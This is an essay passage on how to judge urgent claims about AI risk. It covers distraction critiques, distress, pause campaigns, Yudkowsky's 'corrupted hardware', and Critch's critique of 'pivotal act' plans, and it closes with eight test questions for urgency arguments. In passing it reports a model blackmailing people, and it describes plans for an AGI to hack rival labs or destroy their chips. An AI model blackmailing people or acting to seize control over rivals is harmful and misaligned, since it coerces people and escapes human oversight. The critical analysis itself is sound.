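### Present harms

When scientists found that cigarettes were dangerous, tobacco companies called for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives defend themselves differently, by talking about future catastrophes so that politicians pay less attention to discrimination and deepfakes today. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for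 the moratorium in March 2023 but none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. She praised the industry's voluntary rules seconds later and, by his account, was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act within months.

Von der Leyen may have had other reasons to weaken the law, such as worry about European companies falling behind, so the order of events doesn't establish that talk of extinction led her to do so. The letter's signers also addressed present harms, including propaganda and lost jobs, and asked for watermarks on synthetic content and liability for harm. The executives' failure to pause is weaker evidence than it looks, because the signers called for all the main developers to pause together. Musk is harder to excuse, because he launched a new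 AI company the same year.

If AI executives warn of extinction to distract politicians, they would do so whether or not the danger was real, so their warnings are no evidence of it. But that motive doesn't explain why campaigners who want the companies stopped also believe in the danger. Kayser-Bril himself observes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is, but it may also mean that frightening people is a bad way to sell a product, and that some of the executives believe their own warnings.

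AlgorithmWatch's formal position is milder. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the group takes long-term risks seriously but thinks extreme positions get in the way of governing AI well. AlgorithmWatch competes with safety groups for politicians' attention, so it has its own motive to think those groups get too much of it.

### Distress

Valentine, writing from inside the community, made a more personal charge in a 2022 essay for frightened readers. He argued that some people dwell on the end of the world to avoid an older pain that has nothing to do with AI. As a test, he suggested that if someone's heart races at the thought of AI when nothing they could do in the next few minutes would help, they aren't seeing their situation accurately, even if the danger is real. Some readers recognised themselves in this, but others replied that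 they felt nothing of the kind and still expected AGI to wipe out humanity.

In his later essay about 2028, Valentine recalls his parents' stories of earlier scares. When they were young, people warned them that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. Later warnings were about overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and the end of the Mayan calendar. His father thinks that people who can't face their own deaths see the end of the world everywhere. But his parents also dismissed Al Gore's well-founded warnings about climate change, which suggests that people tired of false alarms can dismiss a true one just as easily.

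A campaigner's distress is weak evidence that the distress came before the belief, because believing that everyone is about to die is also distressing. Distress could produce a false belief, since a person who needs something to fear will find it. But suppose 90 percent of people whose alarm began with private distress seem distressed, and so do 60 percent of those whom the arguments convinced. If the two groups are equally large, seeing that a campaigner is distressed raises the chance that the distress came first only from 50 to 60 percent.

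It would be more informative to know what she feared before she heard about AI, and whether good news ever calms her. Valentine similarly wants a way to tell, if the predicted catastrophe doesn't come, whether distress distorted the prediction or the warning prevented the disaster. He doesn't have one yet, and he accepts that people who are confident in their view of AI may reasonably set his theory aside because it is hard to falsify. The first reader to reply also thought 2028 was too early for a test, because most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period.

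Yudkowsky, who is about as pessimistic about AI as anyone, says he isn't panicking. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he describes staying sane partly by simply deciding to. He could be wrong about his own state, since people can't always see their own distress, but a critic who attributes his views to panic would need some evidence of it.

### A pause whatever the date

Some campaigners, including Holly Elmore, the leader of PauseAI US, say they don't need a deadline. *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) describes people who give up projects that might have their greatest effect in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turn out worse. Elmore says they forget that a project can do some good before its peak, and that AI may come later than the median forecast.

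Elmore's argument depends partly on timing, since she starts by judging that the risk of catastrophe is "too high and too close". One reader objected that campaigners would choose different tactics if they knew whether the current US administration would be making the important decisions. Elmore thinks dates mostly create panic and give listeners something to quibble about.

A recommendation that no forecast can change may be robust, or the person making it may be immovable. The earlier worked example suggests how to tell. When a flaw had a 5 percent chance and would cause a loss of 2,000, acting was worse on average than never acting. If the action is building the next model, even an endless pause is better under those numbers, whatever the date of AGI. But if researchers cut the chance of a flaw to 1 percent, building the model is worth 79 on the same scale, and an endless pause would forgo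 that gain. A campaigner whose position is robust should therefore care a great deal about evidence on safety, even if she ignores evidence on timing.

Elmore wants a pause until it is safe to proceed, so the minister could ask her what result would convince her that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute gave a partial answer in its 2025 statement on superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatures. The statement calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Those conditions are demanding and somewhat vague, but they could be met, and neither depends on a date.

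Someone who thinks no achievable level of safety would justify the risk of extinction could not give such an answer, but that may reflect her values rather than bias.

Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares are immovable in a worse way, because the two always find that new evidence fits their theory. The online appendix to their book lists cases they say match the theory, such as one model blackmailing people and another praising Hitler. They also argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. They may be right up to a point, since bad behaviour that survives training may reveal more than good behaviour that training produced. But if finding blackmail makes the theory more probable, then looking hard for blackmail and finding none must make it less probable, at least slightly.

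### Corrupted hardware

Yudkowsky had warned people about their own certainty long before he wrote the book. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which *[SEQ RERUN] Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* dates to October 14, 2008, he suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". A person with this flaw will sometimes feel justified in breaking a rule for the good of the group, but the feeling "may not be much evidence" that breaking it would help.

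The reasoning is like the minister's about the adviser, except that the person with a stake is oneself. Suppose breaking an important rule is for the best in one case out of a hundred, and a person feels justified in breaking it in 95 percent of those cases and 20 percent of the others. When they feel justified, they are right only about 5 percent of the time.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to keep the rule even when breaking it seems best. He expects people to object that in their case breaking it really is best, but everyone with the flaw would say the same. A rule that people drop whenever they feel sure enough can't protect them from false certainty. He doesn't think such rules are sacred, because a mind that made well-calibrated estimates wouldn't need this one, and a mind that exaggerated the harm of its own selfish acts would need the opposite rule.

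In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a bleak essay about humanity's chances, in which he proposed that people aim to "die with dignity", by which he meant improving the odds of survival, however slightly. He warned readers not to abandon their ethics for desperate schemes, which he expected to fail. One reader replied that such a scheme would be worth trying if it raised the chance of success by one in 100,000. The arithmetic might be right, but nobody can tell whether a scheme raises the chance by that much or lowers it, and a frightened person who has just thought of the scheme is likely to guess that it helps.

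In *RobBensinger's Shortform*, Rob Bensinger, who has worked for MIRI, predicts that as AGI gets visibly closer, people will spend more hours working on AI risk but will also do more "rushed and motivated reasoning" and less creative thinking. He also doubts that a frightening accident would help much, because it might make people more afraid without improving their understanding, and then leave them stuck with bad regulations.

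### One group against everyone else

Some people have planned to stop AI by being the first to build a safe AGI and using it to shut down every other project, perhaps by hacking into rivals' computers or sending tiny robots to destroy their chips. People call this a "pivotal act". The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised the idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), by which time he had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported it.

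Critch agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he thought it was a fallacy to conclude that the first team to build AGI must stop the others itself. Long before it had AGI, the team would probably have built other surprising systems. It could show these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed such systems were possible, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

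He also described how such a plan would distort the judgement of the people carrying it out. The team would have to hire people who could tolerate hostility to the rest of the world. New employees who voiced doubts might look like outsiders, so colleagues would distrust the people most likely to notice a mistake. Once the team had a powerful weapon, its members would face a real deadline of their own making, because they would feel pressure to use the weapon before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves. Other companies that learned of the plan would be afraid and hurry too.

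Some readers thought Critch had misdiagnosed the error. They believed that people who favour a pivotal act have given up on persuading governments rather than overlooked them, and that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan. That is a fair reply, and it shifts the argument to how institutions behave, which people can investigate. In 2022 there was little evidence. Since then, the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models has shown that governments can at least act quickly when alarmed, though they may act badly.

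In his sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argued that it would be safer and more practical for many institutions and states to stop dangerous AI bit by bit. He didn't promise they would succeed, but such a process gives people who don't share the first group's fears a chance to object before anything irreversible happens. If the campaigner ever finds herself planning to sabotage the ministry's data centre, she could start by asking the head of the testing office to look at her reasons.

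## Which questions separate well-founded urgency from convenient urgency?

The minister has now heard from an adviser who wants the tests scrapped and a campaigner who wants the whole programme cancelled, both citing the same two-year deadline. Either could be biased and still be right. Eight questions are worth asking them both. Some are mainly about the person arguing, others about the window or the proposed step. A bad answer shows the minister where to look harder, but it doesn't refute the argument.

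### Did the conclusion come before the window claim?

The question of whether the arguer wanted the step before hearing of the deadline comes from Gregory Lewis's essay on suspicious convergence. Someone who already wanted it has a reason to find the deadline convincing. The minister's staff should check dated records, such as memos, budget requests and speeches, because the arguer's own account of the order may be wrong. Lewis expects Oliver, the opera supporter in his example, to say that he committed to the opera only after concluding, in good faith, that it was best for human welfare. Lewis thinks many such claims, perhaps most, are mistaken, but that it is hard to prove which.

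When one person's history is unclear, the pattern across a group may help. Suppose eight of the ten officials who used to complain about the cost of testing now find the rival alarming, but only three of ten other officials do. That gap suggests bias, unless the officials who complained know more about the rival.

The question counts against people with long experience, because an engineer who has run ten rounds of tests is bound to have opinions about them. A newcomer with no record of past opinions will pass even if he is repeating what his boss told him.

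### Does the advice change with twice the time, or half?

This question adapts a test that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Some people think that safely raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether lowering it would be good instead. Hardly anyone thinks so. But if a change in either direction would make things worse, people must already have the best level of intelligence in that range, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Anyone who believes this needs to explain why. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias, an unjustified preference for an option because it is what we already have.

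The minister can use the reversal test on the head of the testing office. If she says that four months of tests would be too short and twelve would be wasteful, the minister can ask why eight is right. She may have a good answer. Bostrom and Ord accept that the burden of changing can outweigh the benefits, and that a change can be too risky when the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains.

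We can test an urgency argument by varying its deadline. In the earlier worked example, with a two-year deadline, scrapping the tests was better only if the chance of a serious flaw was below about 6 percent. That threshold falls to about 3 percent with a four-year deadline and rises to about 12 percent with a one-year deadline. An adviser who puts the chance of a serious flaw at 5 percent should therefore want the tests back if the rival turns out to be four years away. If he would still scrap them, he needs a reason other than the deadline.

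Advice that stays the same under every deadline can also be correct. Scrapping the tests is better under all three deadlines if the chance of a flaw is 1 percent, and keeping them is better under all three if the chance is 15 percent. An arguer who sees the point of the question can also simply say that his advice would change. The minister could get a more honest answer by asking, before the next intelligence estimate arrives, for written advice for deadlines of 12, 24 and 48 months.

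### Is there a date and a mechanism that shuts the window?

This question tests the premise that an option disappears at a certain time. The minister can ask what the country could do on the last day of the window that it couldn't do a month later. For example, a law might take effect, or a rival might sign up the only supplier of a part. If the adviser replies that catching up gets steadily harder, there is no deadline, and he should estimate how much harder each month of delay makes it.

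A date makes a claim easier to score, but people can still disagree about the score. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, consider an expert who predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years, but not within five. It broke up in 1991, so he was wrong about the five years but much closer to the truth than most of his colleagues. If he had given probabilities for a range of dates, it would have been easier to give him the credit he deserved.

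Some real dangers can't be dated in advance. A burglar may come on any night, but that is no reason to put off installing locks. Someone arguing for urgency can give a rate instead of a date. If a window of opportunity has a 3 percent chance of closing each month, it has about a 31 percent chance of closing within a year.

A detailed mechanism can also be more convincing than it should be. If the adviser's story has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole story has a 33 percent chance of coming true. Listeners may still trust it more than a vague warning because they can picture every step.

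### What finding would end the action, and has anyone looked?

Haydn Belfield's main lesson from the atomic bomb and the missile gap was to check that the rival is really racing. In *Are you really in a race?*, he suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where large computing facilities are and how they are used, and what governments spend. He estimated in 2022 that an American AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $84 billion a year. Spending a thousandth of that, $84 million, to find out whether there was a race would be very good value.

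The adviser should name the finding before anyone looks for it. Otherwise, if spies report that the rival's project has stalled, he can reply that stalled projects often restart. The minister should also ask who is responsible for checking and when they will report, because an adviser can name a reasonable stopping condition and then give nobody the time or money to check whether it has been met.

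A rival that learns the condition may pretend to meet it, for instance by telling its best researchers to keep publishing harmless papers. The condition may also be impossible to meet. Nobody can prove that a large country has no secret project, so an adviser who demands such proof is in effect saying that nothing would stop him. And some actions can't be undone, such as letting strangers download a model, so the ministry should investigate before it takes them.

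### Would the arguer accept the argument from a rival?

Julia Galef, who co-founded a centre that teaches people to reason better, offers two such questions in her book *The Scout Mindset*. She contrasts soldiers, who defend a position, with scouts, who want an accurate map even if it shows something unwelcome. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef’s ‘The Scout Mindset’* (2022) lists both questions among her thought experiments. In the double standard test, people ask whether they are judging others by a standard they wouldn't apply to themselves. In the selective sceptic test, they ask how credible they would find the same evidence if it supported the other side.

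Galef used the selective sceptic test on a study claiming that the soldier mindset makes people successful. She had found many flaws in its methods. Then she imagined that the study had reached the opposite conclusion, and realised she would have been happy to put it in her book. She went back over the studies she had planned to cite and left most of them out.

The adviser could imagine his counterpart in the rival country urging a minister to scrap safety tests because the adviser's country is two years from AGI. If the adviser would call that reckless, he should explain how his own case differs. The campaigner could imagine an accelerationist arguing, on evidence like hers, that only two years remain to repeal every AI law.

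Experiments support this kind of exercise. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran one experiment on how people judge new evidence about social issues and another on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They got some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair. That makes sense, because most people probably think they are being fair already. The minister should therefore give the adviser a specific exercise and not just ask him to be balanced.

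Axt and To (2024) review later work in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* and call the technique widely successful. In one study, people became less overconfident about their answers to trivia questions after listing reasons they might be wrong. In another, people estimated quantities such as the weight of a grand piano. Their guesses were more accurate when averaged with those of an imagined person who disagreed with them than with those of an imagined person who agreed.

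The technique doesn't always work. A related study found that considering an alternative helped only if people found it believable. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, researchers used the technique on people whose ratings of a supplier had a high starting point. It lowered their rating of the supplier on cost and the chance they gave of using the supplier again, from about 74 percent to 68, but made no clear difference to their rating for service.

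Perhaps the technique works because people settle on a view between the two possibilities. That helps if their original view was too extreme, but it would also make someone who had correctly recognised an emergency less alarmed.

Treating both sides' claims alike can also be a mistake. In his *Book Review* of *The Scout Mindset*, Scott Alexander says he would believe a friend who reported seeing a coyote in the California hills but would doubt her if she reported a polar bear. Similarly, if one country has few chips and another has millions, the adviser can reasonably ask for more evidence that the first is two years from AGI than that the second is. But people tend to find their own side's claims more plausible, so this exception is easy to abuse.

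Another of Galef's tests, taken from the economist Bryan Caplan, is to explain an opposing view so well that listeners can't tell you from a believer. The adviser could write the case for cancelling the programme and show it to the campaigner's colleagues. If they think it caricatures their view, he probably can't yet tell whether he would accept their actual argument.

### What else follows from the deadline that the arguer would dislike?

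This question comes from Lewis's point about related beliefs that fail to change. If the adviser really expects the rival to have AGI in two years, then besides scrapping the tests, he should probably want to cancel the data centre he has championed if it won't open for three years, and to spend heavily on keeping spies away from the model. The campaigner may have to drop a five-year plan for public education and support a weaker law that could pass this spring.

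Somebody other than the arguer should list the implications, because people find it easy to think of ones they like. The minister can then ask which ones the arguer accepts and what the arguer has done about them so far.

Galef argues that people feel less need to deny something unwelcome once they have a concrete plan for what to do if it is true. She once spent a week trying to convince herself that she didn't need to apologise to a friend. Then she worked out what she would say if she did, and the apology seemed bearable enough that she could see she ought to make it. Before asking the head of the testing office whether the rival is close, the minister could promise that the office's staff will have other jobs if the tests are dropped. The adviser might find it easier to admit that the rival is ten years away if he had already planned how to make the tests cheaper.

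Someone who accepts every unwelcome implication is probably sincere but may still be wrong, as Ellsberg was when he gave up his pension. Refusing the implications is weak evidence of insincerity. Many smokers believe that smoking kills, and an official may believe in a deadline but lack the courage to cancel a popular project. An implication on the list may also not follow, particularly if an opponent wrote it.

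### Is there a reversible step that keeps the window open?

One question to ask, drawn from the economics of irreversible investment, is whether a smaller step would gain the same time. The ministry might suspend one test for one model instead of abolishing the testing office, or prepare for release while the tests are still running. The campaigner might accept a limit on the size of the next model instead of cancelling the programme and dismissing its engineers. Anyone who rejects every smaller step should be able to explain why only the permanent one would work.

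A step may be reversible in law but hard to reverse in practice, partly because people come to prefer whatever they have. Bostrom and Ord describe a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The researchers asked them to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Most chose to keep what they had, including 60 percent of the customers with reliable service and 58 percent of those with unreliable service. Only about 6 percent of the first group chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the second group had, and about 6 percent of the second group chose the reliable one. Some customers may have had good reasons, such as having already bought a generator, but it is hard to believe that so many in both groups happened to have the service that suited them best.

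After a year without tests, a ministry may see no need for them. Galef's status quo test can help officials check that judgment. They can imagine that the tests had continued and ask whether they would now suspend them. Alexander is sometimes tempted to defend inches and Fahrenheit, but if America already used the metric system, people would think anyone who proposed switching to inches was crazy.

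Looking for a reversible step can also use up the time available to act. If the opportunity really will end in eight months, a six-month trial of a smaller step may leave too little time for the larger one.

### Can an outsider check the reasons?

This question follows from Belfield's warning about secrecy. One commenter on his essay thought secrecy might help explain why intelligence analysts have underperformed in forecasting tournaments. Checking can expose mistakes, and people may also think more carefully when they know they will be checked. Psychologists have studied this second effect as accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's views to someone else.

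Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and affirmative action. Some believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to defend their opinions to another participant. They were told that this person was liberal or conservative, or were told nothing about the person's politics. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, and half afterwards. The researchers scored these thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how far people recognised different sides of an issue and connected them.

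Among people who wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, those who expected to face a stranger with unknown views scored 2.05 for complexity, compared with 1.56 for those who expected to face nobody. When people knew the other person's politics, they tended to move their stated opinions towards that person's. Among people who had already taken a position, accountability lowered complexity, from 1.64 for those who expected to face nobody to 1.39 for those who expected to face the stranger. Those who expected to face the stranger seem to have used their effort to think of reasons why they were right.

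*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock later told the journalist Julie Beck that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement (*The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Beck, 2017). Accountability helps when people learn, before committing themselves, that they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. It also helps if they think the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy. People who think an audience has no right to question them may defend their views more vigorously or stop trying.

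The minister's adviser is a poor candidate for this treatment, because he put his position in writing three years ago. If the head of the testing office questions him, he will probably assume she is protecting her staff and defend his position more firmly. The minister might do better to give the raw intelligence to an analyst who has never taken a position on the tests, and to tell her at the start that an expert she respects will ask how she reached her estimate.

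More complex thinking isn't necessarily more accurate. Even the highest-scoring group in the experiment averaged only about 2 out of 7 for complexity, and nobody could check whether its opinions on the death penalty were correct. An analyst could write a balanced report and still misjudge the rival's timeline by five years. When the reasons have to stay secret, the minister can ask only whether a qualified outsider has seen them.

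### The questions applied to three claims

The table applies the questions to Altman's 2017 warning of a Chinese AGI project, the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and the December 2026 call to replace vulnerable cryptography. "Unsettled" means the public record doesn't settle the question.

| Question | Chinese AGI project (2017) | Pause letter (2023) | Cryptography (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
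| Did the conclusion come first? | Unsettled, though OpenAI stood to gain billions | Unsettled, and probably different for different signers | Yes for governments; not obviously for the companies |
| Does the advice change with the time left? | Unsettled | Unsettled; the signers didn't tie six months to a deadline | The pace would change, but the switch would still be needed |
| Is there a date and a mechanism? | A mechanism, but no known date | A mechanism, but no date | A mechanism, but no date for an attack |
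| What would end the action, and has anyone looked? | Finding no such project; officials reportedly looked and found no evidence of one | Audited safety protocols, in part; the pause never began | Completing the switch; British officials called the discovery valid |
| Would the arguer accept it from a rival? | Unsettled | Unsettled | Probably; two competitors made the call together |
| Does the arguer accept unwelcome implications? | Doubtful; he gave officials no source to follow up | Not Musk, who started an AI company that year; unsettled for most signers | Yes; both companies moved up their own deadlines |
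| Is there a reversible step? | Yes: investigate before paying | Yes: the pause itself, unless it became permanent | Largely; many systems can use old and new methods together |
| Can an outsider check? | Only with difficulty, since he named no source | The argument was public, but nobody could test its central fear | Partly; officials vouched for it, but the methods are secret |

The cryptography call is the easiest of the three to defend, partly because the companies recommended something that organisations would have needed to do anyway. If the companies had instead claimed that they needed to release a new model within a month to protect the internet, that claim would have deserved much harder questioning, even with the same evidence about the weaknesses.

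The warning about China does worst on these questions. The strongest evidence against it is that officials looked for such a project and reportedly found nothing. If they had found one, Altman's stake and his missing source would have mattered much less.

The pause letter is hard to judge because thousands of people signed it. Some had wanted AI development to slow down for years, while others may have signed because GPT-4 alarmed them, so they may not share a single motive. A critic could easily treat Musk as typical of the signers, and a supporter could just as easily choose someone who had nothing to gain.

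### Making an urgent claim testable

The minister shouldn't have to press the adviser for all this. Someone who sincerely believes that the time to act is running out can make that claim easier to check before anyone asks.

The simplest way is to publish predictions with dates and probabilities. Waiting two years to see whether the rival builds AGI would not help the minister, so the adviser should also predict much earlier events. For example, he might give an 80 percent chance that the rival will open a data centre of a certain size by June. Tetlock and Mellers describe several ways people excuse failed predictions, such as saying that they were right but a little off on timing, or that it was sensible to overestimate an enemy because underestimating one is worse. The adviser can avoid the second excuse by keeping his forecast separate from his recommendation. He could say that the rival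 has a 20 percent chance of building AGI within two years, and that this is enough to justify acting.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts, as may have happened with the Y2K bug. This is much less of a problem for predictions about signs that the minister's decision can't affect, such as what the rival will build this spring.

Someone other than the adviser should choose what the adviser has to predict. Tetlock and Mellers warn that people can raise their accuracy scores by adding easy questions. They also describe how managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. An adviser who picks his own questions could build an excellent record on matters that have nothing to do with the deadline.

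A bet gives the arguer something to lose. If an adviser says there is a 70 percent chance of a rival AGI within two years, he should be willing to risk $2 to win $1. Bets about extinction need a different arrangement, because someone who bet on extinction could not collect. The sceptic can pay $100 now, and the person predicting extinction can promise to pay back $200 in ten years if everyone is still alive. Leaving interest aside, the predictor should accept only if he puts the chance of extinction above 50 percent. Bets are better at discouraging deliberate exaggeration than at removing bias. Axt and To find only weak evidence that financial incentives make judgements less biased, and an adviser who has fooled himself will willingly take a bad bet.

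An expiry date limits the damage if the claim is wrong. The minister could suspend the tests for 24 months, after which they return automatically unless the cabinet votes to extend the suspension on new evidence. The default matters because people tend to leave things as they are, so if the cabinet had to vote to bring the tests back, it might never do so.

Stopping conditions work best when people write them down early. In one hiring task that Axt and To describe, committing to the selection criteria in advance eliminated gender bias. The adviser could likewise commit in advance to what would make him withdraw his advice, such as two independent reports that the rival has moved its engineers to other work.

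Outside reviewers can check whether he has kept to all of this. They should look at both his reasoning and his results, because either can mislead on its own. Tetlock and Mellers warn that checks on reasoning can become an empty ritual, while someone who reasons badly may get lucky on a few big predictions.

### How the list can go wrong

Nobody has validated the eight questions as a set. The experiments support parts of a few of them, but they don't show that a minister who uses the whole list will make better decisions than one who doesn't. A researcher could test the list by having people apply it to old urgency claims with the outcomes hidden, then comparing their answers with what happened. The researcher would have to choose the claims without knowing how they turned out, or the test would mainly reflect which alarms became famous.

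The list is also easy to misuse. Suppose a well-founded claim has a 20 percent chance of getting a bad answer to each question, and the answers are independent. About 83 percent of well-founded claims would then get at least one bad answer, so a critic who rejects claims for a single bad answer would reject most of them. A supporter can make a weak claim look well-founded by asking only about its strengths.

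The minister can guard against this by asking everyone all eight questions, including the head of the testing office, and by writing down what would count as a bad answer before hearing any. Starting with whichever visitor the minister already agrees with would also help.
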